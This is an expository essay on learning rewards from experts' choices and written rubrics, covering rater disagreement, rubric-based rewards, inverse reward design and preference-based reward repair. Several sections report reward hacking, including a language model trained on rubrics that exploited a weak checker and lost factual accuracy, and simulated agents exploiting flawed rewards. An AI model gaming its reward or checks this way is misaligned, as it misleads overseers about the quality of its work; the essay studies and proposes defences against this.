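The psychiatrists also disagreed about the responses themselves. Each rated 360 responses on eight qualities, after practising with the scales together in a 90-minute session. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The psychiatrists agreed least in some of the areas where a limit matters most. On a five-point scale, the average deviation was 0.60 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and slightly higher for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, compared with a low of 0.46 for ADHD.

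As with the Novartis chemists, some of this disagreement was about how strict to be, and it would disappear if the psychiatrists compared responses instead of rating them. But other disagreements came from different ideas of what a limit is. For example, the psychiatrists rated whether each response was clear about the AI's limitations. One gave a high mark only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 96% of the cases where the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2.

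Pooling choices from people like this can turn a limit into a mild preference. Suppose three experts compare responses that are equally good except that only one contains the reminder. One expert always chooses the response with the reminder, and the other two don't care and choose at random. Together they choose it two-thirds of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the reminder a value of

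$$\ln\frac{2/3}{1/3} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

so a response without the reminder wins as soon as it is more than 0.69 points better in other ways. One expert considers the reminder essential and two consider it irrelevant, but the fitted score treats it as a small bonus, which is nobody's opinion. Collecting more choices from the same three people would only make the estimate of 0.69 more precise.

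Clinicians can agree much better when the questions are concrete. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six licensed clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians judged each conversation with a 30-item form covering specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one direct question about suicidal thoughts when there were signs of risk. The most serious problem in each of the form's five areas determined that area's rating, so good behaviour elsewhere could not make up for it. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with an overall figure of 0.15 for the three psychiatrists on a version of the same measure.

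The two studies used different conversations and scales, so the gap between 0.15 and 0.77 doesn't measure the effect of the form alone. The six clinicians were also trained and calibrated, received ongoing feedback, and all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test. They may have agreed partly because they had learned the same in-house rules. Their agreement is fine if the aim is to apply a limit consistently, but it doesn't show that clinicians elsewhere would choose the same limit. Somebody also had to write the limits down first, which learning from choices was supposed to avoid.

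Fitting a score to each expert separately would avoid the pooling problem, but this is difficult too. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. They compared prompting, further training and editing the model's stored knowledge. None of these methods matched any expert's exact scores more than 46% of the time. When they edited the model, adding the expert's stated criteria to the expert's background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one.

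Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on tacit knowledge. They also suggest that the experts may have written down their criteria after scoring and been rationalising. Editing a small model may also be a bad way to teach it a scoring rule, since researchers developed the technique mainly for changing facts. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence for tacit knowledge in particular.

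The experts were not consistent over time either. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest differed by one point. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of repeated scores in their main account, and 37.5% could mean three out of only eight. If an expert's scores do drift this much, a model that reproduced the first set exactly would still often disagree with the second. But a one-point change matters much less for a limit unless it moves a proposal across the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

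### Changing how people choose

If experts know a limit but their choices leave it out, better questions or better displays may help. The delivery-game experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with people who had all learned the same reward. Some of the experiments aimed to make people judge the outcomes within a clip (partial return), and others aimed to make them judge the decisions (regret). Besides changing the question, the researchers tried displaying each clip's partial return or regret, and training people to calculate it:

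| Change | Aim | Did choices move towards the aim? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | Outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Display the figure | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Outcomes | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Decisions | No | Yes |

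The researchers compared each group with one that had no such help, and every "yes" in the third column is statistically significant. The last column is based on how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour. The display experiment had around 40 people per group, but the training experiments had only ten, so the details are uncertain. In the new game, people trained to judge decisions reported more trouble concentrating, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate. The researchers attribute the one worse reward to the partial-return method, which can fail to identify the right reward even when people follow it closely.

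Changing the question takes the least effort of the options, but its effect is the least predictable. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that they would consider both the reward so far and where the van had ended up. Their choices moved slightly in that direction, but not significantly. They did move significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended.

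Since everyone in these experiments knew the reward, the differences came from how people expressed what they knew. This is encouraging for experts who know a limit but overlook it when choosing. However, the display showed totals calculated from the true reward, which an engineer would not have. For the pump, an engineer could instead show the pressure next to the output. This needs only a gauge, but the experiments did not test whether showing a raw measurement works as well as showing a calculated total.

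Another approach is to record how strong people's preferences are. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use the fact that people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. Because some people are slower at everything, their method ranks choices from fastest to slowest only within one person or a similar group. It then fits a score that puts a larger gap between the two options when the choice was faster.

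Say an engineer prefers B to C in one second and B to A in three. Let $s_C$ and $s_A$ be B's leads over C and A. The method adds an imaginary choice with a lead of zero at the end of the ranking, and gives the whole ranking the probability

$$\frac{e^{s_C}}{e^{s_C}+e^{s_A}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+1}$$

If both leads are 2, this is about 0.41. If $s_C$ is 16, as it was with the penalty of 20, the value rises to about 0.88. The larger penalty for run C therefore fits better. This evidence still can't distinguish a penalty of 20 from one of 200, because both rank C's gap first. Distinguishing them would require other choices with gaps between those sizes.

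In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data as the standard one to predict preferences equally well. But real response times could mislead it about limits. A doctor might reject one dangerous prescription immediately and need a minute to find the line that makes another dangerous. The method would then treat the slower rejection as a weak preference, even though it is very important.

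Where experts have already scored safety, those scores can be used to correct their choices. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a choice whenever the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. When they refitted the Bradley-Terry model, several of the more conservative models moved up the ranking. The new ranking is bound to agree better with the scores used to produce it, and the researchers had no separate measure of safety to check it against. It also has the same problem as the original ranking, because the models faced different cases.

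Reversing choices also loses information from the scores. If a clinician gives one answer −2 for harmlessness and the other −1, the correction makes the second the preferred answer, but the reward is fitted without the information that both are unacceptable. Fitting the harmlessness scores separately, as Safe RLHF does with its safe and unsafe labels, would preserve that information.

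## How much does a learned model add to written criteria?

A written reward can omit experts' knowledge for two reasons. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts use it in judging but cannot fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". The fast-jet pilots' sense of good handling is probably at least partly tacit. Other knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has written it down yet. The engineers' pressure limit is an example, because they would state it if anyone asked.

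Learning from experts' choices is hard to replace only when their knowledge is tacit, meaning they can't put it into words. If they could write it down but haven't, asking them may be cheaper and more reliable. The Novartis score's low correlation with standard chemical metrics doesn't show which kind of knowledge the score captures, because chemists might have been able to write better metrics. A better test is to write down as many useful criteria as possible, then measure how much a model improves on them by learning directly from the experts' judgments.

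### Three ways to predict a judgment

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, ran this test at Stanford on a very large scale. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Nobody made these judgments for the study. They are records of what happened to each text, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many upvotes a joke received. From these records, the researchers built 42 prediction tasks. The procedure for each task was roughly as follows:

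1. Language models compare texts that did well with texts that did badly, and propose criteria that might explain the difference. The researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.
2. Each criterion becomes both a program that checks it and a prompt that asks a language model to judge it. For a change to some software, a program can check whether tests that used to fail now pass, and a judge can assess whether the author explains what changed and why.
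3. One model predicts the outcome from the programs' results alone.
4. Another model predicts it from the programs' results and the judge's scores together. This is the "written criteria" model.
5. The full model is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the texts and their outcomes. It can also receive the criterion scores, and the researchers report whichever version does better.

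They compared the models on texts held back from training, using the AUC (the same measure as the AUROC in the Novartis study). Here it is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The articulated share is the part of the full model's advantage over guessing that the written criteria also achieve:

$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC of written criteria} - 0.5}{\text{AUC of full model} - 0.5}$$

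In predicting upvotes for stories on a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, the programs alone reached an AUC of 0.609, the written criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Chance is 0.5, so the articulated share of the full model's gain over chance is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%, and the programs alone account for about 37%. Spangher and colleagues call the remaining 43% the articulability gap.

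The share is measured against what one model learned, not everything readers agree on, so a weak full model would make the written criteria look better than they are. For stories, the full model was still improving when the training data ran out, so more data might have lowered the share.

### Expert selections and crowd votes

The table below gives the share for each of the 28 tasks with a usable full model, calculated from the study's AUCs. The share is 100% where the written criteria did at least as well as the full model.

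| Field | Tasks | Average share | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 89% | Accepted code changes, 72% | Competition solutions, 100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 88% | Votes for answers, 74% | Competition solutions, 95% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | Changes to a proposed rule, 85% | Replies to public comments, 88% |
| Journalism | 4 | 85% | Engagement with tweets, 68% | Homepage placement, 95% |
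| Humour | 5 | 83% | Removals from five forums, 68% | Removals from a joke forum, 96% |
| Fiction | 5 | 67% | Removals from four forums, 27% | A list of the best short stories, 100% |
| Academia | 3 | 61% | Citations, 58% | Papers picked for special attention, 64% |

Written criteria for humour, such as whether a joke misdirects the listener before its reveal, recovered 85% of what the full model could predict about upvotes. Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Few of the criteria could be turned into programs, so a language model had to judge whether jokes met them.

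The study also sorted the tasks by who made the judgment. The average share was 89% when editors or judges picked a few winners from a pool, 77% when a gatekeeper accepted or rejected each item, and 73% for crowd votes and similar counts. The differences are statistically significant (p = 0.011).

The choices of editors and prize juries were the easiest to capture in written criteria, possibly because people who select winners often have to defend their choices, which favours criteria they can state. This weakens the claim that expertise is what makes judgements hard to write down, since these choices should then have been the hardest to capture. The gap also tended to grow with the number of people judging (a correlation of 0.46). This fits the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group holds jointly in norms that change too often to write down.

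The study is decent evidence that expert judgment is not especially hard to articulate, but it doesn't show that experts have little tacit knowledge. Peer reviewers are experts, yet written criteria recover a lower share in academia than in any other field. The selections by editors and judges were also the hardest for any model to predict, so written criteria can recover a high share of what a model predicts and still predict little. And the study uses "expert" loosely, since that group includes rewards that users of question-and-answer sites give for good answers.

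### How much of the gap is real?

The gap would shrink if the search had missed some useful criteria. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species they have not yet seen. If many of the criteria in the last round of searching are new, many others probably remain. Let $\mu$ be the share of proposals in the last round that were new, and $G$ the total gain in AUC from searching. If searches find the most valuable criteria first, the missing ones can add at most

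$$G \times \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For story upvotes, $G$ was 0.015 and $\mu$ was 0.367, so the missing criteria should add no more than 0.009. An increase of 0.009 would raise the AUC to 0.674 and the share to 60%.

However, the study's own results exceed this limit. When Spangher and colleagues added criteria from other published search methods, the AUC for stories rose to 0.703, which makes the share 70%. Across 13 tasks, the average gap was 38% with their own criteria and 21% once they allowed for both the added criteria and those still missing. They also tested the formula by stopping earlier searches partway and checking whether the later gains stayed within the estimate. The main text reports that the estimate held at all 30 stopping points, but the detailed results show that it held at only 18.

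The researchers acknowledge that no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. An experienced fiction editor might well add a criterion that a search by language models would miss. Better judging seems less important, since improving the prompts or the judge raised the AUC of the written criteria by at most about 0.05.

The gap would also shrink if the full model had learned to use features unrelated to quality. For example, a joke might get more votes because of the time of day it was posted. The researchers looked for such features in three ways. They scrambled the words of each text to see whether a criterion still predicted success, checked whether it still predicted success among texts of similar length, topic or date, and asked a language model whether the criterion measured the work itself or only its circumstances. To test these checks, they added a footnote mark to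 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others. They detected the mark even when the criterion describing it sounded like a point of comic technique.

For stories, they identified 70 such features, including the number of dialogue marks. Removing their influence lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, which makes the articulated share 70% with the original criteria and 86% with the added ones. So depending on the corrections, written criteria capture between 57% and 86% of the full model's ability to predict story upvotes. The top of this range favors the written criteria, because the correction applies only to the full model and also removes some of the effect of real quality. If long stories tend to be better, for example, removing the effect of length also removes part of the effect of quality.

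After the same correction, the full model still beat the written criteria in only 3 of 13 tasks. Spangher and colleagues call the correction deliberately conservative and do not take the other ten as evidence of no gap. But on one of the three academic tasks, predicting which papers a conference accepts, the full model's score fell from 0.777 to 0.654, below the written criteria's 0.668. Some of the large gap in academia may therefore be spurious, and no audit is guaranteed to find every spurious feature.

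The remaining gap can still matter in practice. In 13 of 16 tasks where people had chosen some items from a group, the full model's top pick matched their choice more often than the written criteria's did. When the two models picked different papers, the full model was right about which was highly cited 4.4 times as often as the written criteria. For stories, the ratio was 1.5. The models also seem to reward different qualities. From 22 stories about a necromancer, the written criteria picked a scene with plenty of dialogue, rising tension and a payoff, while the full model picked a first-person account with a distinctive voice.

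### Merit is not a limit

Nearly all of the study's labels, such as upvotes, prizes and citations, concern merit. They show which texts people liked, not which ones they considered unacceptable. The AUC also measures average fit, so rare limits barely affect it. The gap could therefore be large without reflecting any limits, or close to zero while an important limit is missing.

Removals by forum moderators come closest to limits, since moderators mostly remove posts for breaking rules. Written criteria captured 96% of the predictable part of these removals on the joke forum, although this result depends heavily on posts from one period. On four forums for longer writing, they captured only 27%. The low figure comes from fitting one set of criteria to forums with different rules. This is the pooling problem again, since written limits can work well only for people who share them. When the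 researchers fitted the criteria to just one of the four, a forum about books, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.837 there, compared with 0.606 on the four together.

People also have to interpret a written limit. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. A limit such as "don't give medical advice beyond what the evidence supports" leaves much more room for disagreement than the pump's limit of 10.

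### Using written criteria as a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria in ordinary language against which a person or model scores an item. Medicine has some of the most ambitious examples. HealthBench, a test for medical chatbots, covers 5,000 conversations with about 48,000 criteria that clinicians wrote, and a language model checks each answer against the relevant ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, went a step further and trained models on such scores. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

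$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One of their training questions shows how a rubric can include a limit. A 65 kg patient has dangerously acidic blood, and the model must say how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. A reward for applying the formula correctly would miss this limit, but one of the rubric's seven criteria requires the answer to recommend about 150.

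In this form, though, breaking the limit only lowers the score. The researchers gave a weight of 1 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding a known pitfall. The weights for this question add up to 5.3, so an answer that recommended 500 but met every other criterion would lose 1 point and still score 81%. In another version, which performed best overall, a language model reads the rubric and gives the answer a single score. The model could in principle treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying, but it isn't required to.

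Gunjal and colleagues also tried a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer is concise and contains correct information. Models trained on it did worse than those trained on criteria written for each question. A general list takes less work to write, but a judge given only "contains correct information" could miss that 780 is too much for this patient.

In a separate experiment, they trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

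| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model, given a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics and model-written rubrics based on good answers worked about equally well. A good answer seems to contain most of what a rubric needs, so experts may be able to supply examples rather than criteria. But the test uses physician-written rubrics, which gives an advantage to models trained on similar ones.

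Models scored 37.2% whether or not the rubrics included pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model writing the rubrics was bad at anticipating serious mistakes, which often takes human intuition and expertise. Alternatively, the pitfalls may have prevented some dangerous answers that were too rare to change the average much.

### Recovering written criteria from choices

Learning can be combined with writing criteria, because a language model can turn people's choices into a rubric. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) show a model two answers and which one people preferred. The model proposes criteria that would explain the choice, checks whether a judge using them picks the same answer, and revises them if not. The researchers repeat this for many pairs, then keep a small set of criteria that differ as much as possible from one another.

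A small language model using a rubric derived from only 70 preference pairs scored 80.91% on a standard test of reward models, compared with 78.20% for a model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs. This comparison makes preferences look simpler than they are, because the small model could already judge answers fairly well. Without the rubric, it would have scored about 74%, so the 70 pairs added 6.5 points.

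Seventy pairs are also very few for finding limits. If a limit matters in 1% of pairs, there is about a 50% chance that none of the 70 involves it ($0.99^{70} \approx 0.495$). If a pair does reveal a rare limit, this method is more likely to keep it than an ordinary fit would be, because it selects criteria for being different rather than for explaining many choices.

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had a model write several rubrics for each of 300 difficult pairs of answers. A judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. Part of this gap comes from how the rubrics were rated, because the model that rated them considered how well each one separated the preferred answer from the other. Kawabata and Sugawara also trained the judge to recognise and ignore misleading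 rubrics, which raised its accuracy on a broader test from 81.3% to 87.8%.

Researchers can also extract a rubric from an existing reward model. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a language model to write rubrics, and rewarded it when a judge using the rubric agreed with the reward model's preferences. They did this for two reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from people who knew OpenAI's policies well.

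The rubric extracted for ordinary users placed a high value on concrete results such as code or lists "even if minor inaccuracies", and it favoured accepting the user's premise. The rubric for people who knew the policies included refusing unsafe requests and not inventing facts. This suggests that a learned reward can pick up experts' limits and that those limits can then be extracted in words. But the two groups also saw different prompts and answers, which may explain some of the difference. If one group saw more unsafe requests, its choices would carry more information about safety.

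The changes to the second rubric during training are a warning. Early versions had a "safety gate", which capped the overall score at 3 for any answer that gave instructions for causing harm. Such a cap is much closer to a constraint than a weighted sum is. In the middle of training, safety was one of eight categories and had a default weight of 5%, though sensitive topics had a separate set of weights. Late versions dropped most of the gates and weights and left the judge to balance the criteria.

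Sodhi and colleagues describe this as a welcome simplification, because the gates were easy to misapply and the later rubrics agreed with the reward model more often. They are probably right for most purposes, but a gate that matters in only a few pairs and is misapplied in others will lower average agreement. The reward model may also never have treated safety as a gate. Either way, anyone who wants a firm limit should add it to the extracted rubric and test the result. The researchers say it is still unclear how reliably editing a rubric changes the behaviour of a model trained on it.

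### Incomplete rubrics can be exploited too

A rubric is still a reward written by a person or a model, and it can leave things out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such omissions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions, using another model to check its answers against rubrics. Three stronger models that took no part in the training then judged the results.

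Some of the failures came from the checker. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. For example, a checker might give full credit for "recommends the drug and warns patients with kidney failure not to take it" when the answer only recommends the drug.

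A better checker can't fix a gap in the rubric. After medical training with the strong checker, the three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

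The rubrics' contents probably explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include, and only 8.6% to being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the model met more of the criteria about what to include (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Listing the facts a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. Limits mostly belong with the criteria on correctness and things to avoid, which received little weight, and even a criterion that requires a safety warning can be satisfied with a stock disclaimer. The physician-written criteria in HealthBench were better balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on correctness and things to avoid, but most of their weight was also on what to include.

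Mahmoud and colleagues did not use human judges for these comparisons and ran each training setup only once. They also did not test whether adding more criteria about what to avoid would solve the problem. The lower ratings for conciseness suggest that the judges objected partly to longer answers. But factual correctness also fell, which is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. This may discourage superficial compliance with the criteria, but it can't supply a limit missing from the rubric, and it sometimes removes one that was there. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes looking for defects in a rubric and repairing them before training begins. This changes the written criteria, whereas other methods leave the written reward as it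 is and add a numerical correction.

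## Is it better to correct a hand-written reward than to replace it?

If the engineers discover that their pump reward leaves something out, they can revise it by hand, train an agent on the new version and check the result. They can also replace it with a reward learned entirely from preferences, or keep it and learn a correction term, which is added to the written reward to repair its errors. Keeping it makes sense only if it contains reliable information about what the engineers wanted.

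### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and none of the maps she considers contain any, so a reward that penalised lava would produce the same behaviour on those maps. The robot should therefore consider it just as likely that she meant to penalise lava as that she did not.

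The method assumes that people tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they are considering. If $r$ is the true reward, $\tilde r$ the written one and $\tilde M$ that environment, then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, V_r(\tilde r, \tilde M)\big)$$

where $V_r(\tilde r, \tilde M)$ is the true reward that an agent trained on $\tilde r$ would collect in $\tilde M$. A larger $\beta$ means a more competent author. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes, these candidates need not come from the set of rewards that the author chose from, so they can include quantities the author left out.

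Suppose the engineers wrote the reward "output" for an old pump that could not exceed a pressure of 10. On that pump, "output" and "output minus 20 for a breach" lead to the same behaviour, so both rewards remain plausible. A new pump can produce run C, which scores 14 under the first reward and −6 under the second. A cautious agent judges each run by its worst score under any plausible reward, so it chooses run B, which scores 10 under both.

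This protection disappears if the old pump could already produce run C. Suppose the engineers chose between the same two rewards, with $\beta = 1$. If they cared about pressure, writing "output" would have given them run C, worth −6, instead of run B, worth 10. The formula puts the chance of that mistake at about one in nine million. If they cared only about output, the chance that they would write "output" is 98%. The agent would therefore conclude that pressure almost certainly doesn't matter. The method can protect against a danger that could not arise in the situations the engineers considered, but it treats a limit they forgot as one they didn't care about.

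Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps that were 5% lava. It helped the robot avoid lava even when none of the robot's 50 sensor readings came from a lava detector. All the methods they compared did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and targets, because it could label lava as a target. The researchers chose the hand-written rewards themselves, so the tests don't show how well the formula describes the mistakes people make when they write real rewards.

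Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Comparing worst cases also requires a common reference point, because the candidate rewards have no shared zero. The researchers tried three reference points, and the average behaviour in the original environment worked best.

### Revising by hand

Revising a reward by hand is difficult partly because a change that fixes one situation can break another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward for each environment, then used inverse reward design to infer one reward that fits them all. They tested this with 30 people on a grid task and 60 people on a simulated robot arm task. Compared with writing a single reward for all the environments at once, writing separate rewards took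 51.4% less time on average and produced behaviour with 69.8% less regret in new environments.

The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. When every environment contained all five types of terrain, it did about as well as the usual approach. Participants only adjusted sliders for features the researchers had supplied, and they could see the behaviour they were meant to produce. The study is good evidence that people can set weights more easily one environment at a time, but it doesn't test whether they notice a missing limit.

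Language models can now revise rewards, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods and found that more rounds of revision bring diminishing returns. It suggests that most of the rewards are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Only four of the 30 design choices it tested separately clearly helped. Muslimani and colleagues found that checking the weights against an expert's rankings can also help.

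People who watch an agent can still miss a fault in its reward. Two of the researchers behind the comparison watched trained agents and rated how well the agents completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on ordinary robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involve caring for a patient. The researchers suggest that success in the care tasks depends on quantities that are hard to see, such as contact force.

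### Learning only the correction

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes a method called preference-based reward repair. It writes the true reward as

$$r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $g$ the correction. This equation assumes nothing, because some $g$ always makes it true. The hope is that $g$ is simpler than $r$ and therefore takes fewer labels to learn. For the pump, it could be −20 for a breach and zero everywhere else.

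The method also needs a reference policy, such as an existing controller or a rough imitation of a human operator. It then repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the written reward plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Collect runs from this agent and from the reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in each pair, always comparing one of the agent's runs with one of the reference policy's.
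4. Fit the correction again, using all the labels so far.

Fitting the correction minimises a loss with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L^{+} + \lambda_2 L^{-}$$

The first term, $L_{\text{pref}}$, is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward.

The second term, $L^{+}$, applies to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. It is the average of $g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2$ over those pairs, where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run $\tau$. This keeps the correction close to zero on both runs in each pair.

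The third, $L^{-}$, applies to pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, and averages $g(\tau)^2$ over the preferred runs only. It therefore penalises raising the preferred run's score but not lowering the other run's score. The researchers chose this because most known examples of reward hacking come from rewards that are too generous to bad behaviour. In case a reward is too harsh instead, they reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as labels accumulate.

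### One update on the pump

The engineers' written reward is output, so the first agent produces run C. Suppose the reference policy is an old controller that produces run A. The engineers prefer A, but the written reward gives A 8 points and C 14. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of their choice is then only about 0.25%.

Moving the two scores 10 points relative to each other would raise that chance to 98%. The labels alone don't determine which score should move:

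| Run | Written reward | After raising A by 10 | After lowering C by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| **Run the next agent chooses** | C | A | B |

Raising A adds $10^2 = 100$ to $L^{-}$, while lowering C adds nothing, so the fit lowers C. The next agent then finds run B, which is the engineers' favourite even though nobody has compared it with anything. If the fit had raised A instead, the agent would have copied the old controller.

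In the second round, the engineers compare B with A and prefer B. The written reward ranks these two correctly, so $L^{+}$ keeps the correction close to zero on both, and the repair is complete.

The example assumes that lowering C does not change B. With only one label, a correction that penalises output above 12 fits as well as one that penalises pressure above 10. A reward learned from scratch has the same confounding problem.

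Repair can also stop too early. Suppose a fourth run, D, has an output of 9, and the engineers like it even more than B because it is quieter. Once the agent produces B and B beats A, the labels no longer require any change, so the agent never tries D. The researchers give a similar example. They prove that once retraining stops changing the agent's policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free labels based on regret, and comparisons that cover every run the two policies can produce. But a policy that is at least as good as the old controller overall can still violate some limits.

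### Four faulty rewards

The researchers tested repair on four simulated tasks from earlier work on reward hacking:

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the agent did | Reference policy | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Left out the political cost of restrictions | Kept strict lockdowns even when infections were low | Imitation of real governments | 6,241 |
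| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Favoured cheap treatment over the patient's health | Saved money at the expense of health | Imitation of a standard automatic controller | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewarded average speed instead of short journeys | Blocked the slip road so that cars already on the motorway could go fast | Imitation of a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Gave points at a sprinkler that only made the tomatoes look watered | Stayed at the sprinkler | A policy that waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

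The pandemic reward is the clearest case of an omission because it included health and the economy but not politics. In the other tasks, the reward measured the wrong thing or could be exploited.

After two rounds of labels, repair did much better than every other method on three of the tasks and tied with learning a reward from scratch on traffic. Two rounds amount to 722 labels for traffic and tomatoes, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. Over the whole experiment, repair matched or beat every other method on every task, and its agents always did better than the reference policy.

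The original results came from only three repeats per task, but the researchers later added six more. With all nine, repair significantly outperformed each of the other preference-based methods in at least one round on every task except traffic. Once labelling had begun, none of those methods significantly outperformed repair on any task.

The tomato task helps explain why learning from scratch was less reliable. After 1,800 labels, the learned reward gave points whenever the agent stood on a tomato square, because runs that visited more of these squares had always won their comparisons. The agent then stayed on one square forever. The true reward gives points only for the first visit to each square. The written reward already did this, and its only fault concerned the sprinkler, so replacing it meant relearning what its author already knew.

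Keeping the hand-written reward wasn't enough. The researchers also tested residual reward modelling, an existing method that adds a learned correction to that reward but uses the ordinary preference loss and compares only its own agent's runs. On the tomato task, its agent headed for the sprinkler. Runs that passed more tomatoes on the way were better, so the method raised the reward for the squares along that route, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

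The two new terms in repair, $L^{+}$ and $L^{-}$, both seem to matter. Without them, repair did worse and was less stable on all four tasks. On the tomato task, repair without them raised the score of whatever the reference policy did, and the agent learned to visit the same few tomatoes. Adding both terms to the older correction methods did not make them as efficient as repair, except on traffic. Removing only one term did harm only on the pandemic task, where $L^{+}$ mattered more, and the insulin task, where $L^{-}$ mattered more.

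Correction can work even with a poor reference policy. Results changed little when the researchers replaced the original with a randomly initialised one, which suggests that the reference policy mainly provides a contrast. Correction also worked when the hand-written reward was too harsh. For example, when they removed the term for vehicle speed from the true traffic reward, one round of 361 labels was enough to correct the resulting reward.

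### Errors that the author and the labeller share

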